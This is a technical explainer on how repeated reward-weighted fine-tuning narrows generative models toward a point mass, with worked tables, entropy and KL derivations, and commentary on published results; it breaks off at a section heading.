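# Entropy collapse in generative models repeatedly trained on reward, and regularisation toward a reference model

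## Generative models, rewards and measures of diversity

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. Developers usually train one in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of existing data, and fine-tuning then adjusts it to produce outputs that earn a high score, called the reward. Fine-tuning tends to increase the reward but also make outputs more alike. A penalty for differing from the pretrained model can preserve some of the variety, but it usually lowers the reward.

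In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 45 common animal names as prompts. The reward came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that rates a picture's attractiveness from 1 to 10. The pictures improved at first, but with more training they converged on very similar high-scoring images. The group then randomly disabled parts of the predictor during training, at rates as high as 95%, but the variety still disappeared.

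Newer models show the same tendency. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, a learned score of human preferences between pictures. Normalised reward rose from 0.17 to 0.74, while the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of distinct images in a sample, fell from 72.7 to 36.2. The model lost about half its variety but was still far from repeating a single picture, so "collapse" can refer to quite different degrees of loss.

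### Models as probability distributions

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution p(x) over possible outputs x, and running the model means drawing a sample. The prompt determines the distribution. The formulas below omit the prompt because each applies to one prompt at a time.

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and draws one. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens, p(x) = p(x₁)·p(x₂ | x₁)·p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)…, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives in general form. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. Anyone who can run the model can therefore compute the exact probability of any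 text.

Image generators mostly work by diffusion or by flow matching. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step; Clark and colleagues used 50 steps. Flow matching replaces denoising with a learned velocity. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a simple version, which draws a line from a noise sample x₀ to a real image x₁ and trains a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the time t and the point x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ on that line. Many such lines can cross the same point, and the network learns their average velocity there. To generate an image, the program starts at fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. Computing the probability of the finished image is much harder. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, explain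 that it requires tracking how the velocity field spreads or squeezes probability along the entire path. This is probably one reason image researchers tend to compare samples instead of reporting entropy.

### Where the reward comes from

The reward r(x) is a number that scores an output x. Where quality is a matter of taste, developers usually learn r from human judgements. Annotators pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and a network learns to assign scores that fit their choices. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so an output that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

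Rewards for mathematics and programming can often be simpler. A verifier checks the final answer or runs tests on the code (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*), and the reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A learned score stands in for something else that people care about, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it at best a proxy objective. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the better measure of quality that it stands in for. "Gold" is a relative term. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained on one preference score, HPSv2, and used another, PickScore, as an approximate check on over-fitting to the first. Verifiable rewards narrow the gap between proxy and gold but do not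 always close it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, note that a benchmark may check only the final answer, so a correct number reached by bad reasoning is still marked correct.

### One round of reward-weighting

Reward-weighting turns a reward into a training method with very little machinery. Sample outputs from the model, give each a non-negative weight w(x) that grows with its reward, and retrain the model on the weighted samples. Fan and colleagues prove for flow matching that the weighted loss leads to the distribution

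p_new(x) = w(x)·p_old(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum (or integral) of w(x)·p_old(x) over all outputs and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The reasoning carries over to other models. An example with weight 2 counts as if it appeared twice, so a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the weighted frequencies.

Take three possible outputs, with a weight that doubles for each point of reward:

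| Output | Old probability | Reward | Weight | Weight × old | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Here Z is 1.9. C was less than half as probable as A and is now 1.6 times as probable. The ratio of C's probability to A's has been multiplied by the ratio of C's weight to A's, because Z cancels.

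Exponential weights, w(x) = exp(s·r(x)), are a common choice, and the table uses them with s = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A round is one cycle of sampling, weighting and retraining, and N is the number of rounds completed. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, the reference model q. The first round produces the distribution proportional to q(x)·exp(s·r(x)), which is called a tilt of q with strength s. Further rounds strengthen the preference for high-reward outputs, and in the ideal case the model converges to the single best-scoring output.

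### Entropy, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability: H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), in units called nats. Four equally likely outputs have entropy ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If one of them takes 97% and the others 1% each, entropy drops to 0.17. Exponentiating gives an effective number of outputs, 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. A point mass, with all its probability on one output, has entropy 0. (For continuous outputs such as images, the definition uses probability densities, and entropy falls toward minus infinity as the distribution shrinks to a point.)

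A single round does not always lower entropy. In the table above, entropy rises slightly, from 1.03 to 1.08 nats, because the highest-reward output started out rare and the round made the probabilities more even. Entropy falls in later rounds, once high-reward outputs have most of the probability.

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when they are equal, and its value depends on their order. If p is the fine-tuned model and q is the reference model, KL(p, q) is called the reverse KL and KL(q, p) the forward KL. Suppose q divides its probability equally between photographs and paintings, while p makes 99% photographs. The reverse KL is then 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If p stops making paintings, the forward KL becomes infinite, whereas the reverse KL only rises to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

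*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image models for diversity, overstates the problem with reverse KL when it concludes that a model can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". The missing paintings contribute zero to the divergence, but their probability moves to photographs, and that excess accounts for the 0.69 nats. The penalty is small for dropping rare outputs. Losing a kind of output that made up 1% of the reference adds about 0.01 nats if everything else keeps its proportions. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty maximises expected reward minus β·KL(p, q), where the coefficient β sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalised. The optimum is again a tilt of q.

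Wasserstein-2 distance (W₂) also accounts for how far apart the outputs are. It is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If q puts half its probability at 0 and half at 10 on a line, and p puts everything at 0, half the probability moves 10 units, so W₂ = √50 ≈ 7.1. If q's second half is at 1 instead, W₂ falls to 0.71. The reverse KL is 0.69 in both cases, since it depends only on probabilities. Fan and colleagues chose W₂ for flow models because they could bound it using differences in velocity, without needing the probability of an image.

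### Measuring variety in samples

For language models, "entropy" can mean whole-output entropy or token entropy. Whole-output entropy is H(p) over complete texts, which equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies. A thousand tokens at 0.1 nats each add up to 100 nats, so a model that is nearly certain at every step can still produce an enormous number of different texts. Token entropy, the figure usually found in training logs, is an average over the steps, which removes the effect of length. Neither measure distinguishes texts that express different ideas from texts that express the same idea in different words.

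Answer entropy is closer than token entropy to what a user would call variety on a mathematics problem. To measure it, Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question, grouped them by final answer, and computed the entropy of the groups. They compared ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with RLVR, with the model it was trained from. Token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, so at least part of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. The two measures also differed between two other RLVR models that shared a starting model. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

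Low answer entropy does not guarantee correctness. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that RLVR reduced answer entropy even on questions that the starting model almost never solved, which is consistent with a model settling on one wrong answer. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability c, pass@k is 1 − (1 − c)^k. For example, if model A solves each of two questions 5% of the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second, their average scores with one attempt per question are 5% and 50%. With 64 attempts per question, model A reaches 96% and model B stays at 50%. Pass@k rewards variety only where it leads to a correct answer, so it measures coverage more than diversity itself.

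The usual way to measure diversity in images is to generate a batch and average the distance between pairs. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) does this with LPIPS and DreamSim, two distances based on features that neural networks extract from images. The result depends on whether the paired images share a prompt. A model that draws one fixed cat for every "cat" prompt and one fixed dog for every "dog" prompt has variety across prompts but none within them, and *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) sensibly reports both figures. Distances can also mislead. When *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimised generated images for diversity scores, blurring one of the images sometimes raised the DreamSim score, and plain backgrounds in different colours raised a colour-based score.

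### Entropy collapse, over-optimisation and model collapse

The literature uses "collapse" loosely, and three different failures often share the name.

Entropy collapse is a fall of entropy to near zero during training. Clark and colleagues took the repeated animal pictures as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that the problem is an unavoidable result of maximising expected reward. The second view looks right about the loss of variety when one output scores highest. Expected reward is an average, so putting all the probability on the top output maximises it, even if that output leads the next by only 0.001 and the scores are perfectly accurate. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) points out that a reward grading each picture separately takes no account of how the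 pictures relate to one another. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them earns the same expected reward. Yet *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trained models that settle on a few of many equally good solutions, so the objective cannot be the whole explanation.

Over-optimisation occurs when further gains in proxy reward lower gold reward, which can happen only if the proxy is flawed. Clark and colleagues showed this by rewarding a model for images that were hard to compress. When over-optimised, the model filled its pictures with fine texture and lost their content, and it drew an octopus with more than eight arms. Over-optimisation does not require the outputs to become alike. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 1,000 summaries, half of them padded, and the proxy rewards padding. Training could leave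 it choosing evenly among the 500 padded ones. Entropy would fall only from 6.9 to 6.2 nats, but every remaining summary would be worse than the ones training removed.

Model collapse usually means the decline of models trained on one another's outputs over successive generations, without selection by quality. Xie and Hu attribute it to accumulated errors: finite samples miss rare outputs, the model cannot represent the data exactly, and training finds an imperfect fit. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, unselected retraining would change nothing, because the one-round update leaves the distribution unchanged when every weight is 1. Entropy collapse differs because reward-weighting narrows the model even under those ideal conditions. Both processes can end in a point mass. In the fully synthetic loop that Xie and Hu describe, the probability that a given output is the one that remains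 equals its starting share, regardless of its quality, so an output that began at 20% has a one-in-five chance. Biologists would call this drift. Under reward-weighting, the highest-scoring output remains, which corresponds to selection in biology.

Adding real data to each generation counters drift, as *SynthSentry* (2026) notes in its survey of countermeasures. Filtering out poor samples to prevent model collapse is less straightforward, because it is itself a form of reward-weighting in which each sample gets a weight of 0 or 1. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) observes that practitioners often filter synthetic data before retraining, while earlier theory assumed it was unfiltered.

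## What happens when reward-weighting is repeated

Each further round of reward-weighting multiplies the probabilities by the same weights again. Starting from the reference model q, the first round gives a distribution proportional to w(x)·q(x), the second gives one proportional to w(x)²·q(x), and after N rounds

p_N(x) = w(x)^N·q(x) / Z_N,

where Z_N rescales the total to 1. The rescaling in earlier rounds has no lasting effect, because it divides every output's probability by the same number. Fan and colleagues prove the formula for flow matching as their Theorem 2, assuming that the model learns each round's target distribution perfectly.

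With exponential weights, w(x) = exp(τ·r(x)), the N-th power is exp(Nτ·r(x)), so N rounds tilt q with strength s = Nτ. In the ideal case, ten rounds at τ = 1 and one round at τ = 10 give the same distribution. With finite samples they differ, because a single strong round can only reweight outputs that were sampled from q. If one output scores a point more than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e per unit of strength, so it has grown by a factor of about 22,000 at s = 10.

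Some methods use the reward itself as the weight, which requires positive rewards. The ratio between two outputs' probabilities then grows as (r(a)/r(b))^N, which is also exponential in the number of rounds. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this concentration as one of two reasons why repeated reward-weighting fails in practice for flow models. The other is that positive weights give the model no explicit signal to move away from bad samples.

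A KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's model limits how far each round can move, but not the total distance over many rounds. If the penalty has coefficient β, each round's optimum is the previous model tilted toward higher reward with strength 1/β, so after N rounds the total strength is N/β. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that using a running average of recent models as the reference typically slows this build-up but does not stop it.

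### A four-output example

Suppose a model can produce four outputs, A to D, with starting probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. The best output is also the rarest. With τ = 1, the formula gives:

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.74 | 1.29 |
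| 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 2.16 | 0.97 |
| 5 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 0.42 |
| 10 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.49 | 0.07 |

Output C nearly doubles its share at first and then almost disappears. An output gains probability in a round only if its weight exceeds the model's current average weight. C's weight is always e² ≈ 7.39, while the average is 3.91 in the first round, 7.26 in the second and 9.44 in the third. As the model improves, the average rises above the weight of every output except the best one.

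Most of the reward gain comes before most of the entropy loss. The first two rounds produce 78% of the ten-round gain in mean reward but only 26% of the fall in entropy. The last five rounds add less than 0.1 to the mean reward, while the effective number of outputs drops from 1.5 to 1.07. The exact proportions depend on the numbers chosen, but in this example the entropy preserved by stopping early would be worth the lost reward.

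### Why entropy can rise before it falls

The table also shows a slight rise in entropy after the first round. To see where it comes from, treat the strength s as a quantity that increases smoothly. The log probability of an output under the tilt is

ln p_s(x) = ln q(x) + s·r(x) − ln Z(s).

The derivative of ln Z(s) with respect to s is the mean reward E[r]. Each output's log probability therefore changes at the rate r(x) − E[r], and outputs that score above the current mean gain. Multiplying this rate by p_s(x)·r(x) and summing over outputs gives the rate at which the mean reward itself changes:

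dE[r]/ds = Var(r).

A variance is never negative, so the mean reward keeps rising as long as the model produces outputs with different rewards. By the same calculation, the mean of any other fixed quantity f(x) changes at the rate Cov(r, f), the covariance of r and f, which is positive if outputs with higher reward also tend to have higher f.

For entropy, substitute the expression for ln p_s(x) into H = −E[ln p_s]. This gives H = −E[ln q] − s·E[r] + ln Z(s). Differentiating the first term gives −Cov(r, log q), the second gives −E[r] − s·Var(r), and the third gives +E[r]. The two copies of E[r] cancel, leaving

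dH/ds = −Cov(r, log q) − s·Var(r).

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives this identity for a model that chooses among solution strategies. The variance term has a factor of s, so only the covariance term remains at s = 0. If high-reward outputs are rare under the reference model, the covariance is negative and entropy rises at first as the probabilities even out. The variance term becomes more important as training goes on.

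In the four-output example, the covariance starts at −0.36. Entropy rises to about 1.37 nats near s = 0.5, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, then falls to 1.29 by the end of the first round. Most of this rise and fall is missing from the table because it happens between two rows. If q had been uniform, the covariance would have been zero throughout, and entropy could only have fallen.

Liu describes a negative starting covariance as necessary and sufficient for entropy to rise before it collapses. This is correct for the initial change in entropy, but not for later changes. Suppose two common outputs have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 1 and 0, while a third has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 10. The starting covariance is positive, and entropy first falls from 0.67 to 0.55 nats at s = 1. As the third output becomes more common, entropy rises to 0.88 at s = 1.5,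 then falls to 0.06 at s = 2. Entropy can therefore rise after an early fall, at least if the model can find such rare outputs.

The identity applies to entropy over whole outputs, or over strategies in Liu's model, but not to token entropy. Liu constructs a case in which strategy entropy falls from 2.77 to 2.14 nats while token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27, similar to the split between answer entropy and token entropy in ProRL. This can happen when the remaining strategies allow more varied wording.

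### The limit with one best output, and with ties

To find where the process ends, compare any output x with a best output x*:

p_N(x) / p_N(x*) = (q(x)/q(x*))·(w(x)/w(x*))^N.

If x has a lower weight, the ratio goes to zero, no matter how common x was at the start. When exactly one output has the highest weight, the model converges to a point mass on that output, and entropy goes to zero.

Outputs with the same reward get equal weights, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under q. In the limit, the model's distribution is q restricted to the highest-reward outputs that q can produce, rescaled to sum to one. Outputs with zero probability under q are excluded because multiplying zero by any weight leaves zero. If C in the example also had a reward of 2.5, the model would end with C at two-thirds and D at one-third, and entropy would settle at 0.64 nats.

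Fan and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives a point mass at the output with the highest reward. This result requires a unique maximum, but the lemma does not address ties, so their broader conclusion that unregularised methods "inevitably" converge to a point mass is too strong.

The exception matters for verifiable rewards, where all correct outputs receive the same reward. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by e^τ. A model that starts at 10% correct reaches 94% after five rounds at τ = 1, while the correct outputs keep their original relative proportions. If training instead discards incorrect outputs, the weights are 1 and 0, so the first round removes every wrong answer and further rounds change nothing. Ideal reward-weighting would thus remove wrong answers without narrowing the range of right ones. When models trained with RLVR lose variety among correct solutions, the cause must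 be something the formula leaves out.

Learned rewards rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties can last a long time. If two outputs start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.01, then at τ = 1 the better one has 73% of their combined probability after 100 rounds and 99% after 500. Roughly, outputs whose rewards are within 1/s of the maximum keep much of their probability relative to the best output. A training run of realistic length may therefore end well before the distribution collapses to a single output, even when that is the theoretical limit.

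### What changes for continuous outputs

For continuous outputs, such as the images of a flow model, any single output has probability zero in every round. Convergence to a point mass then means weak convergence, in which the probability of any neighbourhood of the best output, however small, approaches 1.

Concentrating the probability on the single best output requires three extra conditions. The reference model must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of that output. The reward must be continuous there, because a spike at one isolated point has no effect on a model that never samples exactly that point. Outputs outside each neighbourhood must also score below the maximum by some fixed margin, or distant outputs with almost the same reward could keep part of the probability. If the outputs form a closed and bounded set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a continuous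 reward with a single maximiser always meets this last condition.

Ties are also more complicated. If the best outputs fill a region that has positive probability under q, the limit is again q restricted to that region. If they are separate points or a thin curve, their probability under q is zero and the restriction is undefined. *Laplace's Method Revisited* (Hwang, 1980) shows that the limiting distribution depends on the geometry of the set of best outputs. If the set consists of smooth pieces of different dimensions, the pieces with the highest dimension receive all the probability. For example, if the best outputs form a curve and an isolated point, the point receives none.

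If the reward has two isolated peaks of equal height on a line, each peak's final share of the probability is proportional to q(x*)/√|r″(x*)|, where r″ is the second derivative of the reward, which measures how sharply the peak curves. When q is the same at both peaks, the broader one therefore ends with more of the probability. For example, if one peak curves four times as sharply as the other, it ends with one-third of the probability and the broader peak with two-thirds. This happens because more near-best outputs surround the broader peak, and their probability shifts toward the peak during training.

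Convergence is also usually slower when outputs are continuous. With finitely many outputs, there is a gap between the best reward and the next best, so the total probability of all outputs below the best shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Continuous outputs can have rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum. Liu analyses a uniform starting distribution in which the number of outputs within a distance g of the maximum reward grows like g^κ. The average shortfall from the maximum is then about κ/s, where s = Nτ after N rounds. For a smooth peak in d dimensions, the volume of near-best outputs grows like g^(d/2), so κ = d/2 and the average shortfall is about d/(2Nτ). Entropy has no lower bound in this case and falls by roughly 0.35 nats per dimension each time N doubles.

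The exponent d/2 matches the classical result that De Bortoli and Desolneux (2022) describe for a unique optimum with an invertible Hessian, meaning that the peak curves downward in every direction. They consider invertibility restrictive. The rate will differ where the reward is flat in some direction, as it probably is for many small changes to an image.

### From robot control to a proof of convergence

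Reward-weighting is much older than its use on image and language models. Peters and Schaal (2007) developed it in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* to teach robots which motor commands would move a hand along a given path with the highest reward. The robot tried random variations on its current commands, and a regression then fitted a new controller to the trials, giving each trial a weight that rose exponentially with its reward.

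Peters and Schaal built on a 1997 framework by Dayan and Hinton and derived the method as an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The expectation step turns the transformed rewards into weights that add up to 1. These weights define a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected transformed reward, and the bound equals that logarithm at the current controller. The maximisation step finds the controller that maximises this bound, which amounts to maximum-likelihood fitting on weighted data. The expected transformed reward cannot fall, because its logarithm starts equal to the bound and can never be below it.

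They also adjusted τ during training, which sped up learning about fourfold on a toy problem. A simulated arm with three joints learned commands almost identical to the analytical optimum in about two hours of training. They wanted concentration here because a robot arm needs only one good command in each situation.

The EM argument shows that performance does not get worse, but it does not rule out getting stuck at a local optimum. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that this does not happen in the ideal case. For an agent that takes a series of actions, each round multiplies the probability of action a in state s by Q(s, a)/V(s), where Q is the expected total future reward after taking that action and V is the average of Q over the agent's current choices. Q changes as the agent's later decisions improve, so the weights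 change between rounds and the formula with a fixed w^N no longer applies.

For a model that produces one output and receives one reward, Q is r and V is the mean reward. The mean reward rises in each round by exactly Var(r)/E[r], a stepwise counterpart of dE[r]/ds = Var(r). In the general setting, Štrupl and colleagues prove that the value of a state strictly increases whenever Q varies among the actions the agent takes there.

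Their convergence proof first shows that the values approach a limit, because they only rise and cannot exceed a fixed bound. Once the values are close to that limit, each further round multiplies the density of a clearly worse action, relative to that of a near-best one, by a factor below 1, so the probability of worse actions tends to zero. The proof then shows that the limiting values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which only the best possible values satisfy.

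The theorem assumes closed and bounded sets of states and actions, continuous positive rewards, and a starting distribution that is continuous in the actions and gives every action positive density. It also assumes that the learner can represent any distribution exactly, which removes the local optima. Such a learner can move probability directly from a poor action to a distant good one, whereas a neural network with limited capacity may have to pass through worse distributions on the way. When the learner must approximate, Štrupl and colleagues expect it to converge to a local optimum at best.

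When several actions tie for best in a state, the theorem treats them as a single point. It therefore guarantees that their total probability approaches 1, but doesn't determine how that probability is divided among them. The error shrinks geometrically when there are finitely many states and actions, but can shrink more slowly in the continuous case.

The proof covers rewards used directly as weights, with a constant added to all of them if any are negative. The constant does not change which output is best, but it can slow training. With rewards of 2 and 1, the ratio of the better output's probability to the other's grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten rounds. If 10 is added to both rewards, the ratio grows by a factor of only 2.4. Exponential weights avoid this slowdown because the constant cancels out.

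Transforming rewards before using them as weights can favour the worse action if rewards are random, for instance because people disagree about an output. Peters and Schaal had required only that the transformation preserve the order of rewards, but Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.67. With weights of 3^r, where r is the reward, the first action has a weight of 3 and the second has an average weight of 3.67, so the weighting favours the second action despite its lower average reward.

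Smaller steps fix this case. At τ = 0.1, the safe action has a weight of 1.105 and the gamble 1.074, so eleven rounds favour the safe action. One round at τ = 1.1 favours the gamble, although Nτ is 1.1 both times. Many weak rounds are equivalent to a single strong one only if the reward always gives the same output the same score. Most learned reward models do that, but individual human ratings may not.

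### Choosing one output from K

Reward-weighting can occur without anyone calculating a reward. The image service Midjourney generates four pictures for a prompt, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset consists of enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from what users liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when successive models train on data selected this way.

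In their model of one round, the current generator produces K independent outputs, and a person picks output x_k with probability exp(r(x_k)) / Σ exp(r(x_j)), where the sum runs over all K candidates. This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to K. The next generator trains only on the picks. If it fits them perfectly, its distribution is p_new(x) = p_old(x)·M(x), where the multiplier M(x) is the average of

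K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(x_j)))

over K − 1 rivals x_j drawn from the old model. As K grows, the average over rivals settles down and M(x) approaches exp(r(x))/E[exp(r)]. A round of choosing from a very large pool is therefore the same as a tilt of strength 1.

Ferbach and colleagues use this limit to connect repeated selection with the KL penalty. The best distribution under a penalty with coefficient β is proportional to q(x)·exp(r(x)/β), so t rounds of selection from large pools give the same distribution as penalised training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, and twenty rounds to 0.05. Each time people pick their favourites, they therefore weaken an implied KL penalty, even though nobody set one.

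Their result on improvement holds for any K of at least 2. In each round, the mean of exp(r) rises by at least

((K − 1)/K)·Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, though of exp(r) instead of r. In the four-output example with K = 2, it ensures a rise from 3.91 to at least 4.45, and the actual figure is 5.11. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the mean converges to exp(r*) and that the variance vanishes.

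A distribution stops changing once all its outputs have the same reward, even if that reward is low. For example, a person choosing among a model's pictures cannot improve the model if all the pictures are equally bad.

Ferbach and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 covers the distribution itself, assuming that the starting model gives the set of best outputs a positive total probability. If p* is the starting model restricted to that set, then KL(p*, p_t) goes to zero as the number of rounds t grows. This is the earlier result for ties, and it also holds for small K because the multiplier depends on an output only through its reward. Without the assumption, the mean reward still converges to the maximum, but this KL convergence fails.

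Small pools slow the process, because M(x) can never exceed K. With four candidates, an output's probability can at most quadruple in a round, so one that starts at one in a million needs at least ten rounds to take over. A tilt has no such cap. The difference is also large in the four-output example:

| Rounds | Best output's share, K = 2 | Best output's share, unlimited K | Entropy, K = 2 | Entropy, unlimited K |
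|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation, but it only slows the process, since the limit is the same. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) bound how far the multiplier for near-best outputs can differ from its large-pool value. The bound shrinks in proportion to √(ln K / K). At K = 4 that expression is still 0.59, before any constant factor, so the tilt formula only roughly describes a choice among four pictures.

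### Concentration in trained models

Ferbach and colleagues tested these predictions on a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of objects. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 through simulated choices, and retrained the generator on those. When the reward was five times a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes replaced the other nine classes.

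A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it favoured. The class proportions still drifted steadily apart, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others and repeated selection amplified the difference. The ideal formula predicts this growth in bias. If one class has an average multiplier 10% higher than another in every round, the ratio of the first class to the second grows by a factor of 2.6 in ten rounds.

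They also showed that giving different points the same reward can preserve some variety. On a toy dataset of eight clusters, they rewarded points for being close to the centre of one cluster, but clipped the reward so that every point within a distance of 1 scored the same. The theory predicts that the model keeps its original distribution inside that disc instead of shrinking to the centre. In the experiment, retraining only on selected points eliminated the other seven clusters.

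Fan and colleagues' experiments match the formula less closely. They trained a generator of handwritten digits to produce even numbers, with a reward equal to the classifier's probability of "even" minus its probability of "odd". The reward cannot exceed 1, and many clearly written even digits probably score close to that. At τ = 10, two images whose scores differ by 0.001 change their relative probability by only 1% per round, so the ideal update should preserve considerable variety for many rounds. But without a penalty, the samples collapsed. Fan and colleagues present this as confirmation of Lemma 1, but errors in sampling and fitting probably contributed.

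Their tests on Stable Diffusion 3 are consistent with this. They measured diversity as the average distance between images in the feature space of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and used CLIP's text-matching score as the reward. Unpenalised reward-weighting raised the score from 28.7 to 33.6 and lowered diversity from 4.78 to 3.47. RAFT, a method that retrains on the highest-ranked samples, raised the score only to 29.3, about an eighth of that gain, and lowered diversity to 2.05, about twice the loss. Neither model reached the theoretical limit of a point mass, which would have a diversity of 0.

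## How real training algorithms differ from the ideal update

With unlimited samples and an exact fit, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative proportions however long training lasts. Real algorithms use small batches and neural networks, and many take small gradient steps instead of refitting the whole distribution. Each of these differences can remove variety among outputs with equal rewards.

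### Keeping only the best samples

The simplest methods discard the worse samples and fine-tune on the rest. They include STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), which was introduced for reasoning problems, RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023) and ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023). *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with STaR. RAFT draws several responses to each prompt, keeps those with the highest reward and continues training the current model on them. STaR generates one response per problem by taking the most probable token at every step, and retrains from the original pretrained model in each iteration.

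Filtering gives each sample a weight of 0 or 1. Suppose every round keeps the top 10% of a very large sample and no two outputs tie. The second round then keeps the top 1% of the reference model's outputs, and the third keeps the top 0.1%. The table assumes a million equally likely outputs whose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rounds | Share of outputs left | Lowest reward | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) |
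|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 6.9 |

Every round of top-10% filtering removes 2.3 nats of entropy, while the gain in mean reward shrinks from 1.75 to 0.70. The filter also considers only how outputs rank by reward. Under exponential weights, outputs with nearly equal rewards can remain together for hundreds of rounds, but the filter removes nine-tenths of the remaining outputs each round, even if their scores differ only in the third decimal place. This may partly explain why RAFT lost so much diversity for so little reward in Fan and colleagues' tests.

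Choosing the best of K responses compounds in a similar way. If F(t) is the probability that a response scores at most t, the best of ten scores at most t with probability F(t)^10. Three rounds of best-of-ten therefore give the same distribution as one round of best-of-1,000.

With right-or-wrong rewards, an algorithm that filters responses can train only on the correct answers that the model happens to produce. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that a very difficult prompt needs many samples before one passes. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a set of four responses has only about a 4% chance of including a correct answer. A problem that it solves 90% of the time contributes, on average, 90 times as many training examples.

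### Fixed datasets and fresh samples

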